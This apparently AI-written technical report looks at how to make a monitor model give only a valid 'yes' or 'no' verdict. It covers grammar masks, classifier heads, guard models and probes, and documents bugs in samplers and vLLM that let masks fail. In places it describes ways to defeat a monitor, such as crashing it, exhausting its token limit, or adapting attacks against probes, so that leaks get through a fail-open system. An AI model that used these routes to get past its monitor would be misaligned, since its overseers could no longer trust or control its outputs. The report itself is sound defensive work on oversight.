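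### Grammars and misaligned tokens

A finite automaton can't match arbitrarily deep nested brackets, because it can't keep an unlimited count of how many are open. Formats such as JSON need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves, as in "a value may be a list of values". A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can check text against such a grammar. It adds a marker to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket.

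Bhat and colleagues use a grammar of sums such as "(1+2)+3". The checker must forbid ")" after "1", because there is no bracket to close, but allow it after "(1". The last character is the same in both cases, and only the stack distinguishes them.

A grammar's rules apply to symbols such as a number, a comma or the word "true", whereas the model's tokens come from statistics about ordinary text. One token may contain part of a symbol ("tru"), a whole symbol ("true") or several ("}]"). To decide whether to allow a token, the checker has to determine which symbols it would complete, which it would leave unfinished, and whether any continuation could then satisfy the grammar. It must do this for perhaps 200,000 tokens at every step, in milliseconds.

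One simple shortcut is to allow only tokens that match exactly one symbol. The output is still valid, but the mask also blocks some valid tokens, which forces the model into unusual spellings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that such a mask cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths problems from 41.5% to 30.8%. With their own method, DOMINO, which also allows tokens that bridge several symbols, accuracy was 41.8%.

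Existing methods were also slow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that they took either more than a second per token or more than half an hour to prepare a grammar. The paper's tool, GreatGramma, builds a table in advance that lists which sequences of symbols each token could produce from each state. It prepared grammars about 18 times faster than related tools and needed 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The paper also reports that some existing tools masked tokens they should have allowed.

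GreatGramma also had a mistake, which Bhat and colleagues found when they tried to prove GreatGramma correct in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In one example, a symbol consists of any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a". The text "ab" is incomplete, but the published construction allowed the model to end there because reading "ab" returned the automaton to its start state, where ending was permitted. Bhat and colleagues added a separate start state and proved that the corrected checker is sound and complete.

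This is the strongest guarantee available for a grammar mask, but it requires every individual character to be a token. It also requires a whitespace character that ends any symbol and that the parser ignores. Python and YAML may not meet this second condition because spaces carry meaning in them. The paper verifies both conditions for a simplified version of JSON. Its proof covers its own Lean program, part of which is written for clarity rather than speed, and does not cover the faster engines that companies run.

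*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such engine. For each state of the grammar, the engine sorts tokens into those that are always acceptable, those that never are, and those that depend on what came before. It stores the result, so it only has to check the last group while the model writes. The paper reports almost no slowdown, and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang include the engine.

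The engine can also switch between free text and a strict format when the model writes a certain tag. A designer could use this to let a monitor reason freely before it gives a verdict, but the guarantee would then apply only to what follows the tag. A grammar that allows free text until the tag appears also allows a response without the tag.

Researchers who build on these engines tend to assume that the masks are exact. Zhang and colleagues, for example, prove that their generated programs never refer to undeclared names if the engine's mask matches the grammar. They tested that assumption extensively but did not prove it.

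### Answers that never end

The induction proof shows that the text is valid if the model ends it, but not that the model will end it. Every deployed model has an output token limit, and a text cut off partway by that limit is viable but not valid.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "locally constrained decoding" for masks that check only whether a valid completion of any length exists. According to Dang and colleagues' slides for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, such masks may fail to produce a valid output within the token limit, and they distort the model's probabilities.

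The slides illustrate the first with a request to a weather tool. The model correctly fills in the tool's name and the location "NYC", then starts a field called "extra" and writes opening braces until it runs out of tokens. A real decoder would block that exact text, because JSON requires a name between two opening braces. But it would allow endlessly nested lists ("[[[[") or objects with names in them, because after each new bracket the model could still close them all.

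Masked outputs still fail often enough to matter. In a test on requests to software tools, Dang and colleagues kept four drafts of each answer going at once, and 95.26% of the outputs satisfied the JSON format. With sixteen drafts, 95.40% did. Collura and colleagues gave several engines 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens, which they considered ample. XGrammar's output was readable as JSON in 93% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. With no mask, one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, produced readable JSON in 93.6% of cases. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased the share of outputs with the required fields and types little or not at all, because a mask of this kind does not push the model to start closing the brackets and quotation marks it has opened.

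A stricter mask solves this problem by allowing a token only if the text can still be completed within the token limit afterwards. If the text can be completed within the limit at the start, the mask always allows at least one token until the text is complete, because the first token of a shortest completion reduces both the number of tokens needed and the number left by one. When no tokens are left, none are needed, so the text is complete.

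Several groups published versions of this idea in 2026. Dang and colleagues reached 100% in the test above, and their mask slowed generation by 10%, compared with 8% for an ordinary mask. Asadulaev's *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) precomputes d for every state. Under deliberately tight limits, all 90 outputs were valid, compared with 3 of 90 without the rule. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) keeps one complete ending in reserve at every step and gives it up only for a token that has its own verified ending. Collura and colleagues got 100% valid JSON from all three models they tested, though their method took more than twice as long as XGrammar.

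These methods are recent, so a designer shouldn't assume that a commercial service uses one. As far as Dang and colleagues know, none of XGrammar, the similar library Outlines, and OpenAI's interface guarantees a valid output within a token limit.

A one-token verdict avoids the problem. Each allowed token is a complete answer, so d is zero after one step and a limit of one token is enough. The distortion of probabilities that Dang and colleagues describe comes from ignoring how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending, so it doesn't arise when nothing follows the token. The mask only rescales the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" so that they add up to one.

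If the monitor reasons before it answers, it can again hit the length limit before giving a verdict, as the judge in Ayyagari's test did when its explanations ran long. The code can prevent this by cutting off the reasoning at a fixed length and then applying the one-step mask. This guarantees a valid verdict, although the model may have to give it before it finishes reasoning.

### How much grammar a monitor needs

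Suppose the company wants more than "yes" or "no" from its email monitor. It could ask for a short report in JSON with a verdict, the attachment at fault, the rule the email breaks, and a one-sentence explanation.

Zhang and colleagues measure how much freedom a mask leaves by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. Fixed text scores zero because only one token is possible at each step. A choice between "yes" and "no" scores one bit. A free-text field allows almost the whole vocabulary, which for 200,000 tokens is about 17.6 bits per token.

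The table compares three formats for the monitor, assuming an email with four attachments, eight company rules, one token per choice, and a 60-token explanation.

| Format | Freedom | Checker | Can it hit the token limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" or "no" | 1 bit | a list of two token numbers | no |
| Report with fixed choices | 6 bits | finite automaton | no, if the limit covers the longest report |
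| Report with an explanation | about 1,060 bits | automaton or grammar | yes, unless the mask counts tokens |

For a monitor that only decides whether to send an email, the two-token list is the best choice. An engineer can check it by looking up two numbers. It needs no parser, symbol table or Lean proof, and it avoids the code in which researchers keep finding mistakes.

The report with fixed choices is a reasonable second option. It has no nesting, so a finite automaton can handle it, and its length is bounded. The designer also has to fix the spacing, because JSON permits any number of spaces between its parts and a model could keep producing them until it reaches its output limit. The extra fields need not add much time, because Asadulaev's software writes the fixed parts of a format without running the model separately for them, and a field with two possible values needs at most one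 run.

The code can also build a new list of attachments for each email, so the monitor can't name a file that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues do this for database queries, using a list of the columns in the database. In one of their tests, when the model could write any column name, all 90 queries referred to a column that didn't exist. The list made this impossible, but the model could still choose the wrong column from it, just as the monitor could still flag the wrong attachment.

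A grammar constrains the explanation least. It can guarantee a properly quoted string, but the monitor can still write almost anything between the quotation marks, including a reason that contradicts the verdict. If the explanation comes before the verdict, it can also use up the tokens that the verdict needs. If it comes afterwards, it can't affect the verdict, but a report that is cut off partway may not parse as JSON even though it already contains the verdict. A company that wants explanations for its staff can have the monitor write them in a separate call, after the email system has received its one-token verdict.

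## Does a classifier head do better than masked tokens?

A model with a two-token mask still scores its whole vocabulary, and the code then discards all but two of the scores. A classifier head computes only the scores the verdict needs, so it needs no mask. With two classes, though, it computes the same kind of function as a masked model. Its advantages come from how developers train it and from the software it makes unnecessary.

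### One row per class

A language model's last layer turns the text it has read into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The output layer is a matrix with one row of weights, w, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is w · h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A classifier head is a much smaller matrix with one row per class, so it produces K scores for K classes. The software then picks the class with the highest score or, if there are only two classes, compares one score with a threshold.

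*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard model, a monitor for chatbot text, that uses a classifier head. It is a small Qwen language model whose vocabulary layer was replaced with a matrix of 2 rows and 1,024 columns, with one row for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The model can't answer "The" or "I" because it computes no score for either. Neither an email nor a change to the weights can add a third score, so the guarantee of a valid verdict is as hard as the one a mask gives.

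### The same function as a two-token mask

If a mask leaves only "yes" and "no", softmax gives "yes" the probability

p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(z_yes) gives the second form, which is the logistic function of the difference between the two logits. With the logits used earlier, 6 for "yes" and 4 for "no", the difference is 2 and p is 88.1%.

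Each logit is a row of weights times h, so the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is w_yes · h − w_no · h, or (w_yes − w_no) · h. This is a linear classifier with a single row of weights, w_yes − w_no. Conversely, a developer could copy a trained head's two rows over the rows for "yes" and "no" in the vocabulary matrix, apply the mask, and get the same probabilities. If the head also adds a constant to its score, a logit bias of that size on "yes" has the same effect.

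The serving program vLLM uses this equivalence for Qwen3-Reranker, a model that judges whether a document answers a search query. Qwen's sample code computes softmax over the "no" and "yes" logits. According to vLLM's *Qwen3 Reranker*, the server extracts the output-layer rows for those two tokens when it loads the model and turns them into a classifier, which runs faster. Mathematical equivalence doesn't guarantee identical scores, though. In *Mixedbread reranker on vLLM /score*, a user reports that another model converted this way gave different scores from its maker's library and, on large requests, a different ranking. The two set-ups also ran on different hardware, so the conversion may not be the cause.

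Greedy decoding under the mask amounts to a threshold of 50%. A designer who can read the score can choose another threshold, such as holding every email with more than a 20% probability of a leak, which corresponds to a logit difference above −1.39. Sampling under the mask has no fixed threshold and, unlike a head followed by a threshold, draws its answer at random. When p is 88.1%, it returns "no" and sends the email about one time in eight.

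### Guard models that answer in words

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a Meta model to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token in the model's vocabulary, so software can use the first token's probability as a score and ignore the list of violated categories that follows.

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a guard that answers "Yes" or "No" and computes its score, at the default temperature, as (p_yes + α) / (p_yes + p_no + 2α). With α at zero, as in the paper's tests, the score is the softmax over those two tokens. A positive α moves the score towards 50% when the model gives both words little probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6% and "No" 0.2%, the score is 75% with α at zero but 57% with α at 0.01. A trained head can't make this correction because it computes no probabilities for other words.

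OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a developer's written policy, reason about the case, and then write a label. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. If the email company decides to start treating salary data as confidential, it can add a sentence to the policy, whereas a trained head would need new examples and retraining. A head made from the "yes" and "no" rows keeps this flexibility, since the model still reads the instruction.

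OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its more flexible reasoning model. In some launches, it also used as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning. To limit this, it uses small classifiers to decide which content needs the reasoning model. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of cases right, and GPT-5 Thinking, then a leading general model, got 43.2%. The safeguard models support OpenAI's structured output format, but a correctly formatted set of labels was still wrong in more than half of cases.

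### Heads that judge text as it arrives

Chatbots usually show a reply while they are still writing it, so a monitor that waits for the end may be too late. A guard that writes a label would have to write one after every new token. A head produces a new score from each new hidden state. Lenin and colleagues found that this took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply when one graphics processor monitored 64 replies at once.

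The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) offers a fairly close comparison of the two designs. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", while Qwen3Guard-Stream uses trained heads. These are slightly more complex than linear heads because they rescale the hidden state before computing scores. The table gives average F1 scores on English benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are harmful with the share of harmful cases that the guard flags, and 100 is perfect.

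| Model size (parameters) | User prompts, written label | User prompts, head | Replies, written label | Replies, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

The head scored lower in every case. On replies, it had to classify unfinished text, which the Qwen Team gives as a reason for the gap. On prompts, both versions read the whole text, and the gap was smaller, at 0.2 to 1.8 points. The two versions also had different training data, so even the prompt comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer, but it gives no evidence that a head is more accurate.

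HaloGuard 2.0 averaged 83.6 on six reply benchmarks, level with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, which has about five times as many parameters. However, Lenin and colleagues chose HaloGuard's thresholds on those benchmarks and built some of its training data around errors on them, so the score may overstate how well it performs on other data. An earlier version had mostly learned to judge the prompt instead of the reply. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, it classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs.

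*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its streaming monitor reached an F1 above 95, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, after reading on average the first 18% of a reply. The test data came from the same collection as the training data, which probably made the task easier. An email monitor has less need to decide early, because nobody receives the email until the assistant has finished it, so the monitor can compute one score at the end.

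Streaming guards also need a rule for turning many scores into one verdict. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several of these guards, counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two consecutive tokens to score above the threshold, so that one odd score doesn't cause a false alarm. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), whose guard has a linear head at every token, uses a similar rule. The multilingual version of HaloGuard requires three consecutive tokens above the threshold, so whatever its weights, it can't flag a reply of one or two tokens, just as it couldn't if a mask allowed only "safe". The English version avoids this by also triggering on any single score of at least 0.975.

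### Probes on the monitored model

A linear probe is a classifier head on the internal activations of the monitored model. No second model reads the text, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter monitor.

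In the earlier Anthropic study of low-compute monitors, Cunningham and colleagues compared how well probes and other designs detect prompts about biological weapons. They trained every design on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The compute figures in the first two rows are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

| Monitor | Added cost, relative to the main model | Accuracy |
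|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | slightly above a separate model costing 25% |
| Separate smaller models | 0.6% to 25% | generally better with size |

The retrained layer answered with the tokens "harmful" or "not", so in this study the token design was more accurate and the head used less compute. The difference in accuracy doesn't show that using tokens leads to more accurate verdicts, because retraining a whole layer adjusts far more weights than training a probe. The study didn't test attackers who knew about the monitors and tried to evade them.

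Anthropic has since combined the designs. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate models and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In the newer system, a probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For that traffic, a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system flags the conversation. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that read all the traffic.

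*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that the best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed how they combined the scores. Attackers who adapted to the probes still got through.

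A probe works only for someone who can read the model's activations, which a company that rents its email assistant usually can't. It is also trained for one particular model. After a model update, the old probe would still score each email, but the scores might no longer be reliable.

### When the score is not a number

If a calculation inside the network overflows, the head's score can become NaN, the "not a number" value that also results from masking every token. In standard floating-point arithmetic, "greater than" and "less than" comparisons with NaN are always false. A monitor that holds an email if its leak score is greater than the threshold will therefore send any email whose score is NaN.

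Published decision rules often have this form. Kramár and colleagues define a flag as a score above the threshold. Li and colleagues count a token as harmful if its score reaches the threshold and as harmless "otherwise". If implemented literally, both rules let a NaN score through, though production code may check for it first.

A single NaN score can disable a streaming monitor for the rest of the session. The moving average that Cunningham and colleagues used in their earlier study adds half of the latest score to half of the previous average. Once one score is NaN, every later average is also NaN, so a simple threshold never triggers again.

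In a two-stage monitor, what happens to a NaN score depends on the order of the checks in the code. Kramár and colleagues' monitor passes cases that score at or below a low threshold, blocks those at or above a high one, and sends the rest to a language model. A NaN score meets none of these conditions. It is blocked if the program checks for a pass, then for the middle range, and blocks whatever is left. It passes if the program checks for a block first and passes whatever is left.

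This makes the head's guarantee of a valid verdict less reassuring than it sounds. A sampler would often stop with an error, but a threshold turns the same fault into an ordinary "no". Reversing the test fixes this, because the software then sends the email only if the leak score is below the threshold and holds it otherwise. An explicit check that the score is finite also lets the operator see the fault.

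### Swapped labels

A classifier head's outputs are identified by position rather than by name, and a separate setting records which position means "leak". If somebody swaps the two positions in that setting, every verdict is inverted. A monitor that was right about 98% of emails is then wrong about 98% of them, even though every verdict is still an allowed output.

In vLLM's conversion code, the first token in the list stands for "false" and the second for "true", so a developer has to write "no" before "yes". If the order is reversed, an email that should get a leak score of 0.9 gets 0.1. A later version of vLLM checks that the list has two entries, but that wouldn't catch the wrong order.

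Words make this mistake easier to notice, but they don't prevent it. "Yes" from ShieldGemma means that a text breaks the policy, while "yes" in answer to "Is this email safe?" means the opposite. With either design, the operator can test the monitor at every startup with one obvious leak and one harmless email, and start the email system only if the monitor flags the leak and passes the harmless email.

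### What still has to be right

| Assumption | Masked "yes" and "no" | Trained classifier head |
|---|---|---|
| The code has the right token numbers and spellings | needed | not needed |
| The mask or grammar engine works | needed | not needed |
| The sampler respects the mask and stops after one token | needed | not needed |
| The software reads each verdict with the right meaning | needed | needed |
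| The code handles NaN safely | needed | needed |
| The threshold is set correctly | only if the software reads scores | needed with a threshold |
| The monitor runs on every email | needed | needed |

If a head is made from two token rows, the software still needs the right token numbers, but only when it builds the head. With any head, the monitor should pass on only the class, not the score, because a 32-bit score can carry far more information than a yes or no.

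A company that runs its own model and wants to keep its rules in the prompt can build a head from the "yes" and "no" rows of the model's output layer. It then needs no mask or sampler and can choose its own threshold. If it has thousands of labelled emails and its rules rarely change, training a head makes more sense. A company that rents a model through an interface usually can't replace the output layer and has to rely on the restrictions the provider offers.

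## How has the restriction failed in running systems?

A mask or a classifier head makes invalid verdicts impossible only if the software and hardware around it work as the designer assumes. Since about 2018, developers have documented several cases where this assumption failed. In a few, a forbidden output got through, but more often the caller got no verdict.

### A sampler that picked masked options

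PyTorch is a software library that many language models run on. Around the start of 2018, users of version 0.3 found that its random-sampling routine, `multinomial`, sometimes returned options with a probability of exactly zero when run on a graphics processor (GPU). In *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, one user who masked options with minus infinity found that the routine still returned them at a rate of 0.00043 in a run of 100,000. Another user wrote a cleaner test with 50 options per row, 40 of them masked. The test first confirmed that every masked option had a probability of zero, but the sampler still picked masked options on two different machines.

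The mask and softmax had both worked, and the fault was in the next step. It appeared consistently with scores between −10 and 10 but disappeared with a range of 1 or 100, so a designer who tested only with those ranges would have missed it. At the first user's failure rate, the email monitor would have produced a stray output for about 430 of every million emails.

Version 0.4 fixed the problem only partly. PyTorch's *multinomial*, the note on a further fix from early 2019, identifies a cause in how the routine adds up probabilities. To draw a token, the routine computes a running sum of the probabilities, picks a random number between 0 and 1, and selects the first token whose running sum reaches that number. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.6, "The" is masked and "no" has probability 0.4. The running sums are 0.6, 0.6 and 1. "The" adds nothing to the sum, so no random number can select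 it.

A GPU computes these sums in parallel and groups the additions differently for different positions. Because computers round after each addition, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. A running sum can be slightly lower than the one before it, or rise slightly at a masked token, which gives that token a tiny interval. The old code identified masked tokens by comparing neighbouring sums, and rounding made that unreliable. The corrected code checks the token's own probability instead.

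A yes-or-no monitor is less exposed to this rounding than a monitor with more possible answers. If only two tokens have a positive probability, every other addition adds exactly zero, and the one remaining addition gives the same result however the GPU groups the additions, so the running sums never decrease. But the total can still round to slightly less than 1, so the sampler needs a safe rule for when the random number is above the last sum.

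In 2021, PyTorch's *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior* changed the routine again. It switched the sums from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, with a warning that they might still sometimes decrease, and made the routine's results repeatable when they did.

These defects are in the past. According to PyTorch's current documentation, `multinomial` treats options with zero weight as unavailable when it draws without replacement. vLLM mostly avoids `multinomial` because it slows vLLM down. In vLLM's November 2026 code, the standard sampler divides each probability by a random positive number and picks the largest result. A masked token's result is zero, so it is never picked over a token with a positive result.

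However, vLLM has several samplers and picks one based on the chip and settings. On Nvidia GPUs, turning on top-k or top-p can switch to a different sampler. One route for AMD chips still calls `multinomial`. According to a comment in the code, the function that finds the largest value gives wrong output on PowerPC processors when PyTorch compiles it. Greedy decoding depends on the same kind of function, so it isn't automatically safer than sampling. A designer should test the monitor on the chip and settings it will use in service.

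### A grammar that started too late

Several reports from 2026 concern monitors that reason before they answer. vLLM normally leaves the reasoning unrestricted and applies the grammar once the model writes an end-of-reasoning marker. If vLLM misses the marker, its mask keeps allowing every token, so the answer is unrestricted too.

The marker became easy to miss when developers combined reasoning with speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass and accepts those consistent with its own predictions. One accepted batch can contain the end of the reasoning, the marker and the start of the answer. Before processing such a batch, the software decided whether to apply the grammar. The model was still reasoning at that point, so the software did not apply the grammar to the start of the answer.

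*[Bugfix] Grammar ignored when reasoning ends within speculated tokens* (sfbemerk, 2026), a correction proposed to the vLLM project in February, reproduced the fault with Qwen3-8B. The request required JSON, but the prompt asked the model to wrap it in formatting marks. The answer included the marks and was invalid without the correction, but was valid JSON with it.

*[Bugfix] Fix reasoning end token missed by should_advance under async scheduling* (oneraghavan, 2026) described a worse variant in May. The software looked for the marker in the latest tokens but could miscalculate where they began. In one case from a live system, the marker was at position 5,974 and the search started at 5,975, so the software never recorded that the reasoning had ended and never applied the grammar.

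Another developer pointed out that correcting the search was not enough, because the software would find the marker only after the model had written the rest of the batch without a mask. The grammar engine could also miss an opening brace that the model had written in that batch, and would then require another. oneraghavan withdrew the change in favour of one that checks each batch before adding it to the answer.

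Such a check takes time. *[Bugfix] Validate post-reasoning structured output tokens in spec decode*, a similar proposal from April by liuyanyi, left the check off by default after liuyanyi saw a significant slowdown with one custom marker. The release notes for version 0.27.0 list a change that makes vLLM carry the grammar across the end of the reasoning when speculative decoding is on. This probably closes the gap, but operators who need the guarantee should test it with the model they use.

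The email monitor can avoid this problem. Without a reasoning phase, vLLM applies the grammar from the first token. A designer who wants the monitor to reason can have it reason in one call and give its verdict in a second call with reasoning switched off. Speculative decoding has little benefit in the second call, because the verdict is only one token.

### A setting that turned enforcement off

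In June 2026, a vLLM update began to enforce formats on many requests that call software tools, which triggered errors in several models. In *The latest community version appears to be buggy*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a participant working on a fix suggested setting `VLLM_ENFORCE_STRICT_TOOL_CALLING` to false. The errors became rarer, but four of the six test results that a user then posted included invalid JSON. The participant explained that the setting disables all guidance of the output, so structured outputs "essentially become a no-op".

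The vLLM developers soon reversed part of the update, so by default vLLM enforces a tool's format only if the request asks for strict checking. Within a few days, the same request could have run with enforcement, without it because of a setting, or without it because of the new default. A well-behaved model returns valid answers most of the time in all three cases, so an operator who only watches the answers may not notice the change.

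The code around a mask also changes quickly. vLLM developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, according to the project's blog (vLLM, 2026). The project runs up to 266 automated test jobs against them, but whether a server enforces the mask can still be answered only for a particular version and settings. Version 0.26.0, for example, stopped converting logits to 32-bit numbers in the sampler, which vLLM lists as a speed improvement. That doesn't affect a mask, but a designer who relies on a logit bias should check whether it brings back the rounding errors that can change a close verdict.

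### A number outside the vocabulary

A mask has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If a vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, numbered from 0 to 199,999, the mask has no entry to allow or forbid number 200,000. Before version 0.24.0, a sampler that vLLM uses for speculative decoding could return the number one past the end of the vocabulary. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail*, a July 2026 record in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, the engine turned that number into −1 and passed it back to the model, crashing the process. Everyone using that server lost service until somebody restarted it.

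This flaw did not produce a false "no". OSV's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality. The rating covers only the server. If the email system sends messages whenever the monitor is down, anyone who can crash the monitor can also get a confidential file out.

### Anthropic's errors in 2025

Large providers have had trouble with token selection too. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first effects to August 5, and the company closed the incident on September 17. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

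The other two bugs affected how tokens were chosen on Google's TPU chips. From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's account, mentions Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. Anthropic reversed the setting on September 2 and added tests for unexpected characters. The last bug was in the compiler that translates code for the chip. The servers' approximate method for finding the highest-scoring tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and Anthropic switched to an exact method.

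Nobody reported that these bugs broke a mask. If an error corrupts the logits before the mask is applied, the answer is still "yes" or "no", although the choice between them may be close to random. The mask also makes such an error harder to notice, because the operator sees an ordinary-looking answer instead of, say, a Thai character in an email verdict. A faulty search for the top tokens is more dangerous to the mask itself, because if it runs after the mask, it can drop both "yes" and "no" and leave only forbidden tokens.

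Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chips, and the bugs were hard to trace because their symptoms differed from one kind to another. A company that rents a monitor usually can't tell which chip the monitor ran on when it judged an email.

### When no verdict arrives

The proof that a correct mask allows only valid text leaves open whether an answer arrives at all. In practice the email system has to handle three results, "yes", "no" and nothing, and there are many ways to get nothing:

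- **The server rejects its own output.** In July 2026, paolovic, in *tool_choice*, reported that forced tool calls to the model GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24.0 ended in an internal server error. The grammar engine had rejected tokens that the model had already written. A working mask would have ruled those tokens out, so the mask and the grammar had probably fallen out of step. Several users in the Nvidia thread had similar errors, and one got rid of them by turning off speculative decoding.
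- **The request hangs.** When paolovic's request offered four tools and set no limit on the output, no reply ever came, and the program calling the model had to give up by itself.
- **The reasoning uses up the token limit.** In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, a thread on vLLM's forum about version 0.18.0, a user describes extracting data from scanned documents with Qwen3.5-9B. On dense pages the model reasoned in long loops until no tokens were left for the answer. The user tried to cap the reasoning, but the software ignored the setting without a warning.
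- **The grammar can't be prepared.** Before version 0.26.0, a grammar that failed to compile could crash vLLM's engine. That version also added a time limit for compiling patterns in one of its grammar libraries.
- **The service declines the request.** A mask stops the model from writing a refusal, but a provider can still reject the email before the model reads it, for instance because a separate filter objects to the content.

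Some of these failures depend on what the email contains. A random network fault affects harmless messages and leaks alike, but a long, confusing attachment can make the monitor exceed its reasoning limit every time. Someone trying to smuggle out a file can look for such an attachment.

Retrying helps only with temporary faults. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* (2026), a programming recipe for content moderation, allows three attempts but doesn't retry permanent errors, such as a request for a model the provider has retired. A monitor that still calls GPT-4o after its shutdown will get an error for every email. The software then needs a rule for what to do when there is no verdict.

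### Failing closed and failing open

Suppose the company sends 10,000 emails a day, one in 1,000 of them leaks confidential data, and the monitor returns no verdict for 0.5% of them, or 50 a day. If the system fails closed, it holds all 50, and on most days every one of them is harmless. If it fails open, it sends all 50, and a leak gets out about once every 20 days.

Let q be the share of leaks among emails without a verdict. Holding these emails does less harm on average than sending them if q times the harm from a leak is greater than (1 − q) times the harm from a delay. If q is one in 1,000, a leak has to do more than 999 times as much harm as a delay. That is easily true for a customer list delayed by ten minutes, but it may be false for a bid with a deadline that is held all weekend.

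These figures assume that failures are random. Under attack, q can be close to one, because the attacker can choose an email that breaks the monitor or wait until the server is down. Failing open then gives almost no protection. Failing closed lets anyone who can crash the monitor stop the company's mail, but staff will notice that quickly, whereas they may never notice a leak.

An hour-long outage would also leave the company in the example holding about 400 emails, too many for a person to read carefully. The system can queue them and resubmit them when the monitor returns, or send them to a simpler monitor on a separate server. As held emails accumulate, people face more pressure to switch the monitor off "until it is fixed", so a reliable server makes it easier to keep failing closed.

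Delaying some actions causes harm. If a monitor checks an AI system's commands in a chemical plant, a crash of the monitor's server shouldn't block an emergency shutdown. The designer can choose a default for each kind of action, such as letting a shutdown through but holding a command to open a valve.

### Hardware errors

Chips sometimes compute a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. That is roughly one for every 400 years of running a single GPU. The true error rate is higher, because the count includes only errors that engineers noticed and that stopped the training.

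Most such errors in a monitor would either change a logit slightly or change it enough to produce a wrong but valid verdict. An error in the mask itself could allow a forbidden token. vLLM stores the mask with one bit per token, so a single flipped bit is enough, but the sampler would still have to pick that token over "yes" and "no".

How the verdict is encoded matters more. If the software passes it on as 0 or 1, one flipped bit is enough to mark a leak as harmless, and the result still looks valid. The words "yes" and "no" differ in length and in every letter, so one flipped bit can't turn one into the other. Any change that doesn't produce the other word produces a string that the email system can reject.

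### An exact check in ordinary code

The email system can protect itself against nearly all of these faults with a few lines of code after the monitor:

```python
try:
    answer = ask_monitor(email, timeout=10)
except Exception:
    answer = None

if answer == "no":
    send(email)
else:
    hold(email)
```

The program sends an email only if the monitor answers exactly "no". It holds the email after a "yes", a stray token, an empty answer, an error or ten seconds of silence. The program behaves this way with any monitor, even one with no mask, so an engineer can verify it by reading the code, without trusting the sampler or the grammar engine.

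Writing the test the other way round, so that the program holds an email only on "yes", undoes most of the benefit:

| Fault | Answer | Holds only on "yes" | Sends only on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler picks a masked token | "The" | sends | holds |
| Server skips the grammar | "yes" in formatting marks | sends | holds |
| Reasoning uses up the limit | empty | sends | holds |
| Server crashes or hangs | none | sends, if the program ignores the error | holds |
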